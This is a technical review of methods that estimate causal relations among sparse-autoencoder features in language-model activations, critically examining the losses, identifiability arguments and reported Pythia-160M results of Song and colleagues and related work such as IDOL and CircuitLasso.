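In *Understanding Language Models 2*, a later summary of this work, Xiangchen Song (2026) still describes the ambiguities as shrinking to the level of single features or groups under added assumptions about sparsity and support. He recommends first checking that separately trained SAEs find the same features, then estimating the relations between them, and finally testing those relations by intervening on the network. The first check helps detect features that depend on the random starting values, but it cannot detect an absorbed edge, because in the two-feature example the penalty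 would lead every successful training run to the same wrong model.

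## Jacobian-based and direct estimators

The theorems compare models that fit the activations perfectly. An estimator has to find such a model from a finite sample by adjusting weights until a loss is low. TDRL and IDOL use nonlinear networks, in which no single weight represents an edge, so they estimate edges from the networks' derivatives. The linear model of Song and colleagues represents each relation with one coefficient, which the loss can penalise directly.

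### Training TDRL and IDOL

Both methods train a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a distribution q(z_t | x_t) over features, together with a network r that computes the innovations:

ε_t = r(z_t, z_(t−1))

Training maximises the average of

log p(x_t | z_t) + log p(z_t | z_(t−1)) − log q(z_t | x_t)

where z_t is a sample from the encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards features that are probable given the past. The third rewards a wide distribution q, so the encoder pays for any precision that the reconstruction does not need.

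The network r is there for the second term. Neither method has a formula for the density of the features given their past, but both assume a density for the innovations, and the change-of-variables formula converts one into the other:

log p(z_t | z_(t−1)) = Σ_i log p_i(ε_t,i) + log |det J|

Here J is the Jacobian of ε_t with respect to the present features z_t.

Training fails without the log-determinant. For a single feature with ε_t = c (z_t − μ), where μ is the value predicted from the past, J is just c. If the objective contained only the log-density of ε_t, the network could set c to zero, which would make every innovation zero, the most probable value, whatever the features were. The term log c prevents this because it goes to minus infinity as c approaches zero. It also lets c depend on the past, so the network can learn that some pasts make a feature more variable than others.

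In TDRL, the function for innovation i takes feature i at the present token and all past features. J is therefore diagonal, and its log-determinant is a sum of n logarithms. In IDOL, the function also takes the other present features, so J has an off-diagonal entry for every possible instantaneous edge. Li and colleagues add to the loss the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, including the derivatives with respect to past features.

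### Reading edges from a Jacobian

Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA*, justify reading edges this way when the variables are observed directly. They assume that nonlinear ICA can recover the innovations from the data, up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each. Reordering the innovations only reorders the rows of the Jacobian, and transforming one only multiplies its row by a nonzero factor, so neither creates nor removes zeros. If the graph has no cycles, exactly one row order makes every diagonal entry nonzero, so the order can be recovered too. The nonzero entries off the diagonal then give the arrows and their directions. This generalises the linear non-Gaussian method to nonlinear relations and avoids conditional independence tests, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

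The argument fails at its first step when the features are hidden. In the linear model, the Jacobian from activations to innovations is (I − M)A⁻¹, so its zeros depend on the mixing matrix A as well as the graph. IDOL instead differentiates with respect to its estimated features. The resulting entries describe the true graph only if those features match the true ones, so the method still depends on the identifiability theorem.

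There are practical difficulties too. In IDOL's own simulations each innovation is

ε_t,i = z_t,i / s

where s is 1 plus a contribution from the past plus feature i−1 at the same token. The derivative with respect to feature i−1 is −ε_t,i / s. Since the innovation is positive as often as negative, so is the derivative, and averaging it over many samples would make a real edge look like a missing one. One has to average absolute values. These are almost never exactly zero in a trained network, so one also has to choose a threshold.

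The size of an entry is also an imperfect substitute for a count of edges. If a feature becomes ten times larger, all derivatives with respect to it become ten times smaller, although no edge has disappeared. Training can therefore lower the penalty by enlarging the features, unless some other part of the objective fixes their scale.

### The loss of the linear model

In the linear model, the network r reduces to a formula:

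ε̂_t = ẑ_t − M̂ ẑ_t − Σ_τ B̂_τ ẑ_(t−τ)

Its Jacobian is I − M̂ with respect to the present features and −B̂_τ with respect to the features τ tokens earlier, so no differentiation or averaging is needed.

Song and colleagues compute ẑ_t with a linear encoder and the reconstruction x̂_t with a linear decoder. Their loss is

E[ Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² ] + α E‖ε̂_t‖₁ + β (‖M̂‖₁ + Σ_τ ‖B̂_τ‖₁)

where E is the average over the data, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and α and β are weights.

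The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures the size of the innovations and is based on the Laplace distribution, whose negative log-density is |ε| plus a constant. A Gaussian would give ε²/2 instead, but rotating the innovations does not change a sum of squares. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. Nonlinear methods can assume a Gaussian because the network r can reshape any continuous distribution into one, but the linear formula cannot do this, so the assumed density matters.

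The third term penalizes edges. If it drives M̂ and B̂_τ close to zero, the innovations nearly equal the features, and the second term becomes the usual sparsity penalty of an SAE. The method is therefore like an SAE that penalizes only the part of a feature's value that other features do not predict.

M̂ is strictly lower triangular. This rules out cycles and loses no generality, because the order of the hidden features is arbitrary. The zero diagonal also excludes the trivial solution M̂ = I, in which each feature perfectly explains itself and all innovations vanish when B̂_τ is zero. The determinant of I − M̂ is always 1, so its logarithm is zero and can be left out of the loss.

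### What keeps the features from shrinking

The encoder has a determinant of its own. If ẑ_t = W x_t with a square matrix W, the log-density of an activation under the model is

log p(x_t | past) = −‖ε̂_t‖₁ + log |det W| − n log 2

The loss of Song and colleagues has no term corresponding to log |det W|. They describe their innovation term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the estimated innovations is from a Laplace distribution. The full divergence also subtracts the entropy of the innovations, a measure of how spread out they are. Given the past, this entropy equals log |det W| plus a constant that depends only on the data. The printed loss omits the entropy and keeps only the sum of the innovations' absolute values.

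Without the missing part, the loss has no minimum. Multiplying the encoder by a small number c and dividing the decoder by c shrinks the innovation term by the factor c but leaves the reconstruction, M̂ and B̂_τ unchanged. For any invertible encoder, if M̂ and B̂_τ are set to zero, the whole loss approaches zero as c does. The loss as written therefore does not favour the true directions over any others.

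Something must therefore fix the scale in practice. The paper describes neither a log-determinant nor a limit on the length of the feature directions. In the language-model runs, Song and colleagues keep only the largest features at each token (TopK filtering), but rescaling all features does not change which ones are largest. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of all weights, is a more plausible candidate. Small features need large decoder weights, so weight decay limits the shrinking. How far the features would shrink depends on the settings. With the weight decay of 6 × 10⁻⁴ used in the three-feature test, they would settle at roughly a quarter of their true size if α was 0.1, as in most of the language-model runs, and the entries of A had variance 1. The features clearly did not vanish in the language-model runs, since Song and colleagues interpret a feature by collecting tokens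 on which its value exceeds 3.0.

Fixing the scale is still not as good as including the log-determinant. Many SAE implementations fix the length of each feature direction at 1. Suppose there are two independent Laplace features with mean absolute value 1 and no relations, and their directions a_1 and a_2 have length 1 and meet at 60 degrees. Then

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = z_1 (a_1 − 0.2 a_2) + (z_2 + 0.2 z_1) a_2

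so a_1 − 0.2 a_2 and a_2 reconstruct the activation equally well, with a blend as the second feature. The new first direction has length 0.917. Rescaling it to length 1 gives these innovation terms:

| Features | Mean absolute values | Sum | Sum with log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 and z_2 | 1 and 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.917 z_1 and z_2 + 0.2 z_1 | 0.917 and 1.033 | 1.950 | 2.037 |

(The last column omits a constant shared by both rows.) The loss is lower for the blend when lengths are fixed, but lower for the true features when the log-determinant is used. The bias disappears when the directions are perpendicular, so it may be small for unrelated features in a 768-dimensional space. It could be larger for features with similar directions, such as months and full dates, which are the features whose instantaneous relations one wants to measure. The problem would barely affect an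 MCC, since the blend has a correlation of 0.98 with z_2.

The log-determinant would not take much compute here because W is the same for all samples. Training would need one determinant per update, whereas IDOL needs a new Jacobian for each sample. But the log-determinant requires a square encoder, and most of the language-model runs have 3,072 or 6,144 features for activations with 768 entries. Song and colleagues argue in a footnote to their preprint that the mapping can still count as invertible if the features are sparse. Even if they are right, a wide linear encoder has no determinant, so training would need another measure of how much the encoder compresses the data.

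### How the weights α and β affect training

The effect of α in the language-model runs is consistent with some shrinking. Song and colleagues varied it for a model with 3,072 features and five lags, trained on activations of Pythia-160M:

| α | Reconstruction loss | Innovation term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0227 | 4.3849 |
| 0.001 | 0.0191 | 2.4572 |
| 0.01 | 0.0118 | 0.3910 |
| 0.1 | 0.0128 | 0.1448 |
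| 1.0 | 0.1121 | 0.5252 |

From α = 0 to α = 0.1, the innovation term falls by a factor of 30, while the reconstruction improves. Better prediction from earlier tokens is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In the models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the past accounted for at most about 80% of activation variance. If the same holds here, removing the predictable part would reduce the typical size of a feature by a factor of about two. The rest of the drop must come from smaller features, sparser features or relations within the token. The results do not include feature sizes, so one can't tell these explanations apart.

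The reported size of the lagged coefficients rises with the penalty β, from 0.0003 without a penalty to 0.0013 at β = 0.1 and 0.0053 at β = 1, although a stronger penalty would normally be expected to shrink them. Song and colleagues conclude that the relations are naturally sparse and that a large β disrupts the optimisation. The second conclusion is well supported, since the reconstruction loss jumps from 0.0128 at β = 0.1 to 0.8950 at β = 1. The first is less secure because, without a penalty on edges, small coefficients could also mean that training had not moved them far from small starting values, or that weight decay held them down.

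Adding bias terms to the encoder and decoder made no difference worth mentioning, with a reconstruction loss of 0.0129 either way.

### Learned edge masks

One can give each possible edge a switch instead of penalising the size of the relation. Lachapelle and colleagues do this for lagged relations in their work on mechanism sparsity. The transition function for feature i receives g_ij z_j in place of z_j, where the switch g_ij is 0 or 1. During training each switch is random, and the method learns the probability that it is on. Because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative, training replaces it with a smooth approximation. The penalty is the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of edges.

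Learning a random on/off switch for each possible edge keeps the transition functions nonlinear. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, a penalty on the switches cannot be lowered by enlarging a feature, and it needs no derivatives of the transition function. Turning a switch off also removes the dependence at all feature values, including values absent from the sample, which the Jacobian penalty does not guarantee. But 3,000 features need 9 million switches per lag, the random switching makes training noisier, and some switch probabilities may end up between 0 and 1, leaving those edges undecided. Switches for instantaneous edges must also exclude cycles, for example by allowing only edges from lower-numbered to higher-numbered features.

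The guarantee depends on which quantity the theorem concerns. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem is about the number of lagged arrows, so masks suit it well, while IDOL's is about the lines of a Markov network. If features 1 and 3 both influence feature 2, there are two arrows but three lines, so a model with the fewest arrows need not have the fewest lines.

Masks would not fix the linear model either. In the earlier example of month names and full dates, the original and absorbed models each have three edges, so counting edges does not distinguish them.

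### A sparse autoencoder followed by regression

The simplest option is to train an SAE first, freeze its features, and then predict the features at each token from those at earlier tokens. Song and colleagues use this as their baseline, with the regression

z_t = Σ_τ B̃_τ z_(t−τ) + error

Least squares has no bad local minima, and the method can use an SAE that someone else has already trained and interpreted. The regression can also handle an SAE with many more features than the activation has entries, because it doesn't require inverting the mixing map. However, the relations between features can't influence which features the SAE learns. The SAE's loss ignores token order, so if the SAE blends two features, the regression can only describe how the blends depend on each other.

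This baseline also leaves out instantaneous relations. Even with perfect features, it estimates (I − M)⁻¹B_τ rather than B_τ. In the example of months and dates, B has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8), and month names raise the date feature by 0.5 within the token. The regression returns the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.8). The 0.25 is a false lagged edge from months to dates, which appears because a month feature predicts its own next value, and that value then acts on the date feature at the same token. A researcher could correct this by adding a second step, which makes the procedure VAR-LiNGAM applied to SAE features. The regression errors equal (I − M)⁻¹ε_t, and if the innovations are independent and non-Gaussian, the linear non-Gaussian method recovers M from them. Multiplying the regression coefficients by I − M then gives B_τ.

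Freezing the features removes the main ambiguity of the linear model, since the mixing matrix can no longer absorb an instantaneous edge. But the result then depends on which features the SAE finds. The two-step regression gives an instantaneous edge from months to dates if the SAE finds the original features, and a lagged edge of 0.4 if it finds the absorbed ones. The guarantee for the relations is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the SAE found the right features. Sparsity of the features might provide some of that evidence, but the SAE's reconstruction error can't.

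Song and colleagues also tried a version between the two approaches, building their linear model on an SAE from Gemma Scope, a collection of pretrained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To keep the evaluation manageable, they used only the 2,034 most frequently active features of about 16,000, and trained on 5 million tokens. But if a discarded feature influences two that remain, the model may include an edge between them even though neither affects the other.

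All of these linear methods have many parameters. With 3,072 features and 20 lags, the lagged matrices contain 189 million coefficients, while the encoder and decoder together have fewer than 5 million weights.

### Cost at the scale of a language model

The full Jacobian in IDOL grows with the square of the number of features. For 3,000 features and a single lag, it has 3,000 rows and 6,000 columns, or 18 million entries. At four bytes each, these take 72 megabytes per sample and 72 gigabytes for a batch of 1,000 samples. The loss includes these entries, so training has to differentiate them again, which takes more memory.

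Song and colleagues measured how much time and memory IDOL needs to compute Jacobians. They report that a single Jacobian at several thousand dimensions takes about ten seconds on a modern GPU, and that training needs millions of them. Both time and memory grew faster than linearly with dimension. The ten-second figure is only a rough guide, however. According to their appendix, the measurements ran on 32 CPU cores with 400 gigabytes of memory because the computation did not fit on a GPU. The plotted measurements also stop at 1,000 dimensions, on a time axis that already extends to 12.5 seconds.

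The total time also depends on whether one such computation covers a single sample or a whole batch, which the description does not specify. A million Jacobians at ten seconds each would take 116 days. A run of 50,000 updates, the length of the three-feature test, would take about six days if each update needed one Jacobian, but 16 years if each of its 51 million samples needed one. The memory limit is firmer evidence. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS did not scale beyond 16.

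Song and colleagues add that the limitation applies broadly to similar methods, since they rely on comparable Jacobians or more complex algorithms. This seems too strong for TDRL, which needs only the diagonal of its Jacobian. The computation needed for its derivatives therefore grows much more slowly with dimension, although TDRL cannot represent instantaneous relations. Methods that use masks also avoid computing the full Jacobian. IDOL's limit of 200 dimensions therefore comes from its penalty, and a nonlinear model with another kind of penalty might handle more dimensions.

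The linear model did not have this problem. In simulations with 128 to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples each, its MCC stayed at about 0.9, and training time grew roughly linearly to a few hours. The lagged matrices were random, with 10% of their entries nonzero. The instantaneous graph was a chain in which each feature added half its value to the next. As in the smaller test, the innovations were Laplace and each series had only two time steps.

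An MCC of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds for this particular chain. Consider an estimate that misses every instantaneous edge, with ẑ_i = z_i − 0.5 z_(i−1). If these differences are roughly uncorrelated and equally variable, then far along the chain the variance of z_i is

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

times the variance of ẑ_i, so their correlation is √(3/4), or about 0.87. A model that has found none of the instantaneous relations would thus score nearly as well as the reported result.

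The penalty even favours that outcome at the smaller sizes. Song and colleagues weighted the coefficients in M by 10⁻³ and those in B by 10⁻⁵. With 128 features, absorbing the whole chain into the lagged relations removes 0.064 from the penalty. It at most doubles the sum of the lagged coefficients, which adds at most 0.016 times their average size to the penalty. The absorbed model therefore has the lower penalty if the nonzero lagged coefficients average less than about 4, or less than about 0.5 with 1,024 features.

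None of this proves that the trained models missed the chain. The study shows that the method can process a thousand dimensions and find approximately the right features. But it does not report errors for M or B at these sizes, so it remains unclear whether the method recovers the graph at that scale.

### The three-feature test

The smaller test is the only simulation in which Song and colleagues compare the estimated matrices with the true ones. They trained a model with some 30 coefficients on about 51 million samples, so sampling error is not a concern. It remains to be explained why the estimate was correct, given that an absorbed model fits just as well and has a much lower penalty.

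The theorem does not explain it, because the simulated process is unstable, as mentioned earlier. With the stated matrices, (I − M)⁻¹B has the rows

(0.4, 0.6, 0)

(0.08, 1.12, 0)

(0.016, 0.224, 1)

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which a certain combination of features grows or shrinks at each step, and all of them must be below 1 in absolute value. Here they are about 1.18, 1 and 0.34. The paper's formula, which omits M, gives 0.4, 1 and 1, so the process fails that version of the condition too.

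Independent starting values would contain enough information to identify the mixing matrix, but the printed loss does not use it. At a step without a past, the innovations are (I − M̂)ẑ, which is (I − M)z for the true model. The absorbed model has features (I − M)z and M̂ = 0, so its innovations are the same. If the code instead uses the first-step features themselves as the innovations, the absorbed model does better than the true model, with an average innovation term of 1.33 for that step compared with 1.5.

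Weight decay on M and B favours the true model, but too weakly to offset the penalty on M. The squared coefficients of M and B add up to 2.60 in the true model and 2.71 in the absorbed one. With a weight decay of 6 × 10⁻⁴, this favours the true model by about 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the penalty on M favours the absorbed model by 4 × 10⁻⁴. Weight decay also acts on the encoder and decoder, where its effect depends on the random mixing matrix, so it could make the true model the preferred one for some matrices and not for others.

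A more convincing test would use a stable process, long series with the first steps discarded, and many random mixing matrices and starting weights. For the linear model, the theory predicts that even a well-designed estimator will often return the absorbed graph in such a test.

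## Relations recovered from language model activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check estimated matrices against true ones the way they can in a simulation. Song and colleagues instead test whether their model finds relations that a reader of the text would expect, and whether its features do as well as ordinary SAE features on standard benchmarks.

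### Training on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues trained their linear model on activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768 numbers per activation. The activations came from running Pythia on 50 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection that includes court opinions, computer code, emails and Wikipedia articles. They switched off the training software's usual shuffling to keep the tokens in order.

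The experiments tested models with 768, 3,072 and 6,144 features, using either 5 or 20 lags. They also tested TopK filtering with 25 or 100 features per token, which made training more stable. The two larger models converged within 50 million tokens, but the 768-feature model was less stable, so the examples come from the larger models, mostly the one with 3,072 features and 20 lags. The identifiability theorem covers only the 768-feature model, so it does not apply to these examples.

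With 20 lags, each ordered pair of features has 20 coefficients. Song and colleagues keep the largest for each pair and call the result the aggregated matrix. This matrix includes relations that exist at any lag but does not show whether they span one token or twenty. If they take the maximum of the signed values, as the description suggests, the matrix also omits most relations in which one feature suppresses another, because a negative coefficient is the largest only if all 20 are negative.

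### Selecting and labelling features

Song and colleagues start from the relations between features, whereas interpreting an SAE usually starts from individual features. They interpret only the features connected by the 100 largest entries of the aggregated matrix or of M. They also tried 200 entries but found 100 sufficient. The aggregated matrix for 3,072 features has 9.4 million entries, so the examples come from roughly the top 0.001%.

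They then run 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model and record each token at which a selected feature exceeds 3.0, together with its prompt. An annotator reads these tokens and prompts and writes a label. Many tokens are only parts of words, so the annotator has to infer the complete word.

The evidence for a label is therefore a list of tokens at which the feature has a high value. Song and colleagues do not report what share of these tokens fits each label, or whether a second person could use the label to predict where the feature is active. They view the tokens as "consequences" of the feature's activation, but the network processes a token before it computes the features there, so the labels describe text the network has just processed rather than text it is about to produce.

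### The relation recovery score

Before looking at arbitrary text, Song and colleagues tested three relations that they expected to find:

- **Legal text:** passages that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED".
- **XML files:** a label for the text encoding, followed by tags such as "UTF-8" or "!DOCTYPE".
- **Emails:** forwarding or reply markers such as dashes, followed by common words such as "Subject" or "Thanks".

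For each type they collected one set of texts with the pattern and one without it. They looked for the two features that were most active where the pattern occurs and inactive in the contrasting texts. If i and j are these features, the relation recovery score is

B_ij / σ(B)

where B_ij is their coefficient in the aggregated matrix and σ(B) is the standard deviation of the matrix entries. The baseline is an SAE followed by a regression of its features on their past.

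| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Linear temporal model | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

The choice of the pair depends on the features' activity, not on the coefficient between them, so if the matrix contained only noise, we would not expect that particular entry to be large. The scores of 19.95 and 8.63 are therefore some evidence that the model links features that occur in sequence.

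The comparison with the baseline is much less informative, because the score depends heavily on how sparse the matrix is. Suppose a share p of the entries have the same value c and all others are zero. The standard deviation is then c√(p(1 − p)), so each nonzero entry scores

1 / √(p(1 − p))

The score is 3.3 when 10% of entries are nonzero and 20, about the score for legal text, when one entry in 400 is nonzero. At that density, a matrix of 9.4 million entries could contain almost 24,000 nonzero entries, all with the same score, so none would stand out.

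The temporal model has a penalty that pushes its coefficients towards zero. Song and colleagues mention no such penalty for the regression on SAE features. Without one, rarely active features can easily get large, badly estimated coefficients, which raise σ(B) and lower the score of every other pair. A fairer baseline would apply the same penalty to the regression. The current comparison can't separate the benefit of learning features and relations together from the benefit of a sparse matrix.

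Taking the maximum over lags can also give unrelated features high scores. If the coefficients at each lag were independent standard Gaussian noise, the largest of 20 would average 1.87, with a standard deviation of 0.53. An average pair of unrelated features would then score about 3.6, above the email relation's 2.66. Real coefficients will not be distributed like this, but the example shows that a score of 2.66 means little without other pairs' scores for comparison.

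The score depends on the scale of the features too. Doubling the values of the "affirmed" feature doubles every coefficient that leads into it but hardly changes the standard deviation of the whole matrix, so the score nearly doubles. Scaling every feature to variance 1 and reporting the chosen pair's rank among all pairs would avoid most of these problems.

The contrasting texts help to select the features but do not test the relation, because Song and colleagues used the model that they had already trained on the Pile, and its coefficients are the same for legal and non-legal text. They also report only one pair per type of text, without error bars. In an appendix, they compare a score of 20.02 with 2.39 for the baseline, apparently for the same legal test. If so, the advantage is a factor of about 8 instead of the 37 implied by the main results, and they do not explain the difference.

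They also tested the features themselves, using pairs of words that differ only in gender, number, comparative form, tense or negation. If a model represents number consistently, the features should change in the same way from "cat" to "cats" as from "dog" to "dogs". The average correlation between such changes was above 0.86 in every category. This is a reasonable result, but they report no corresponding figure for a standard SAE or for changes from different categories. The tense list also includes "read"/"read" and "cut"/"cut", where nothing changes, so the correlation is undefined.

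### Relations found in the Pile

The main examples from ordinary text are:

| Type | From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged | Official terms ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | 0.99 |
| Lagged | Nationality adjectives ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow nationality ("brands", "name") | 0.81 |
| Lagged | Official terms ("senate", "military") | Objective adjectives in formal usage ("fast", "incomplete") | 0.74 |
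| Same token | Citation of an appeal, with volume number | Citation with volume number and series | 0.23 |
| Same token | Signals of a coding format (HTML tags) | Content in that format (HTML elements) | 0.16 |
| Same token | Month ("March") | Full date ("March 23, 2000") | 0.02 |

The example words support some labels better than others. "March" and "March 23, 2000" clearly fit labels for months and full dates. "Japanese" and "Italians" fit a label for nationality, but "brands" and "name" are ordinary nouns that can follow almost anything. The label "nouns that follow nationality" already includes the relation the example is supposed to demonstrate. "Fast" and "incomplete" are adjectives, but neither is especially formal.

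For the nationality relation, Song and colleagues also say that the coefficients at different lags "contribute consistently to the aggregated score". This is hard to reconcile with taking a maximum, because only one lag contributes to a maximum.

The coefficients within a token are much smaller than the lagged ones. If the date relation was among the 100 largest entries of M, as the selection procedure implies, then fewer than 100 of about 4.7 million possible entries exceed 0.02. Such weak relations would be expected if training absorbs instantaneous edges into the lagged relations, but the true relations could also be weak. Feature scales also affect the coefficients, and Song and colleagues call the 0.23 "normalized" without defining the normalisation.

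Their appendix lists 14 more lagged relations. Some are general, such as those from the pronouns "I" and "you" to "will" and "have", or from the sign "<" to HTML tags. Others are very narrow, such as the one from people named Wynne to "sat", as in sitting in Parliament. Among the same-token examples, a feature for "https" leads to one for "https" with "://", and a feature for "module" leads to one for "module" with "exports". In both cases the second feature covers the first feature's token and its neighbours, so the relation may reflect overlap between the features more than the influence of one concept on another.

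Song and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick the examples, but they do not report how many of the 100 strongest entries had a plausible interpretation, or how often a person would find a plausible link between two randomly paired features. They concede that the clearest relations follow explicit syntax and that strongly related features tend to respond to very similar prompts. Features that both respond to court opinions could predict each other just because they occur in the same type of document. In *Understanding Language Models 2*, Song does not treat the examples as a complete mechanistic explanation of the network.

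### Conflicting labels and arrow directions

The same feature numbers appear in several examples with quite different labels:

| Feature | Labels in different examples |
|---|---|
| 2592 | Location of a court; "decision" and "observance"; "research"; "magazine"; "module" |
| 227 | Citation of an appeal; "research" with nearby nouns; "https" with "://" |
| 1856 | Technical error message; volume number in a citation; "license" |
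| 1657 | Official terms such as "senate"; tags such as "UTF-8" |
| 1124 | Objective adjectives such as "fast"; label for a text encoding |

The labels may conflict because the examples come from several training runs, and runs with different seeds number their features differently. But Song and colleagues state that the main and further lagged examples use the same setting, and some labels conflict even within a single list. If all the examples come from one run, these features respond to several unrelated things, and each label describes only some of them. For example, an arrow between "research" and "research with nearby nouns" would also link a court's location and the citation of an appeal.

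Features 1657 and 1124 appear as a pair twice, with the arrow reversed and the features described differently. The main examples show an arrow from 1657 (official terms) to 1124 (adjectives), while the appendix shows one from 1124 (an encoding label) to 1657 (XML tags).

Another problem is that the same-token arrows in the lists contradict the printed model. In that model, M is strictly lower triangular and its columns are the sources of the arrows, so arrows can only run from lower-numbered to higher-numbered features. All eight same-token arrows run the other way, for example from feature 1582 for months to feature 363 for full dates. The lists may treat the rows as the sources, in which case the fitted model has full dates influencing months. Or the code may define M the other way round, in which case the lists are correct. Song and colleagues have published their code, so someone could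 check this. The same mistake would be harder to notice in the lagged matrix, because its arrows can run in either direction.

### Comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders

SAEBench is a collection of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how accurately a few features can classify text. Absorption occurs when a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one activates instead, for example when a feature for words beginning with "s" is inactive on "short". For automated interpretability, a language model writes an explanation of each feature, and the score measures how well that explanation predicts where the feature is active.

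| Measure | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Linear temporal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0110 | 0.0097 | 0.0108 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.6555 | 0.7141 | 0.6736 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0141 | 0.0280 | 0.0139 |
| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 0.6791 | 0.6822 | 0.6883 |

The TopK SAE is better at reconstruction and probing, while the temporal model has half as much absorption and about the same interpretability. Overall, the temporal model's features perform on par with those of SAEs, as Song and colleagues expected. Adding relations to the model thus seems to do little harm to the quality of the features. None of these tests measures whether the relations are correct.

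The statistical tests also concern only the features. Song and colleagues tested whether the three models' reconstruction losses are equivalent, treating differences of less than 0.001 as negligible, and report that every comparison passed. A comparison passes only if the entire 90% confidence interval of the difference lies within this margin. But in the table, the TopK SAE's loss is lower than those of the other two models by 0.0013 and 0.0011, so the test samples must have had different average losses from the benchmark.

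For a model with 16,000 features, the reported average absorption is 0.0136, with a 95% interval of ±0.0002, while the benchmark result for that size is 0.0167. Absorption is low in both cases, but the interval's precision is misleading.

### Seeds, longer lags and larger models

Most runs used a single random seed, and Song and colleagues ran two more for robustness. They do not report whether the same relations appeared again, which would be one of the most useful checks on the examples. *Understanding Language Models 2* recommends a suitable first step, a version of the MCC that matches features between two training runs instead of matching them with true features. One could then count how many of the strongest edges connect matching features in both runs.

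An exploratory model used up to 100 lags, grouped into bins of 10, 20 and 50 tokens. It found relations such as "monument" to "from" and "seek" to "opportunity". Song and colleagues attribute the additional relations to the greater flexibility of longer lags. But "seek" and "opportunity" usually occur within a few tokens of each other, so 20 lags should have been enough to capture that relation. The new run may have learned different features. Song and colleagues give no coefficients and leave a systematic study to future work.

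They also trained a version without lagged relations on the larger Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000 features. Its reconstruction loss was 0.0059, compared with 0.0108 for a model with about 6,000 features. The smaller model's four benchmark results are identical to those of the temporal model in the comparison with SAEs, so it may be the same model. If that model was trained on Pythia-160M, the two versions differ in language model as well as number of features, and the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

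With more training data (500 million tokens for Pythia and 300 million for Gemma), the full absorption rate was 6.5% for Pythia and 1.3% for Gemma. Each concept split into an average of 1.04 features in Pythia and 1.27 in Gemma.

The experiment with a pretrained SAE from Gemma Scope is more relevant to the relations, because the SAE's features were learned before any relations were fitted. One lagged relation leads from function definitions to variable definitions and data types, and another from statements of algorithmic problems to the structure of their solutions. Within a token, the model linked code indentation with the boundaries of code blocks. These relations are plausible, but Song and colleagues again give no coefficients or counts.

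### Later graphs over language model features

No one seems to have independently replicated the Pythia results yet. Several papers from 2026 build other kinds of graphs over features, but most either ignore token order or do not claim identifiability.

The work closest in spirit is *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* by Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026). They averaged the activations at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, over all tokens of a prompt. This removes the temporal order, so their edges correspond to an instantaneous graph for a whole prompt. They trained an SAE with 256 features, 13 active per prompt, on 300 examples from each of three reasoning datasets. For each dataset, they fitted an acyclic linear graph to the 64 most frequently active features. The graphs have 226, 260 and 234 edges, or about 6% of the entries in each 64 × 64 adjacency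 matrix.

To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it influences. They divided the effect for features with many outgoing edges by the effect for random features. The average ratio was 5.65, compared with 3.38 for the features with the highest variance and 2.48 for those with the largest values.

This intervention takes place inside the fitted linear model, not in the network itself. Setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by the feature's value times its fitted coefficient, so the score measures only the fitted coefficients. Many random features, unlike those chosen for their many edges, have no outgoing edges and therefore no effect, which pushes the ratio up to its cap of 10. The result therefore does not show that the edges exist in GPT-2.

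There are other reasons for caution. Meherab and colleagues report a random baseline of 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, which would be a strange coincidence if they had computed it separately for each. The highest score, 5.77, came from LogiQA, a dataset of logic questions. According to the paper's plot, the LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores their context in separate fields. The paper nevertheless interprets the chain-like shape of the LogiQA graph as a sign of sequential deduction.

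Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look at relations across layers instead of tokens. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the SAE features z_i and z_j at two places in the network, where i comes before j in the computation, and minimises

‖z_j − Aᵀ z_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁

summed over the data. Because the order of computation is known, the direction of each edge follows without any theorem. The method needs only one pass through the network to record the features, and they applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

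CircuitLasso was tested on InterpBench, a benchmark of networks with known circuits, using 16 synthetic cases and one real task of predicting which name completes a sentence. It reportedly matched the accuracy of leading intervention-based methods with a fraction of the computation. The relations in Pythia have not been tested against known answers in this way. However, the InterpBench test concerns components such as neurons and attention heads, while the evidence for SAE features is a qualitative case study and a downstream classification task. Each regression also includes only two places in the network, so the method can report a direct edge when a feature acts through an intermediate layer.

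Yin and colleagues state that their linear model is an approximation. They do not appeal to identifiability theorems, because independent noise and the absence of hidden causes hold only approximately in a language model. They call the result a "dependency skeleton", a map of the strongest dependencies among the recorded components.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) makes a weaker kind of map. It connects SAE features that occur together in texts from one subject area, and adds a second graph to explain links across layers for a given input.

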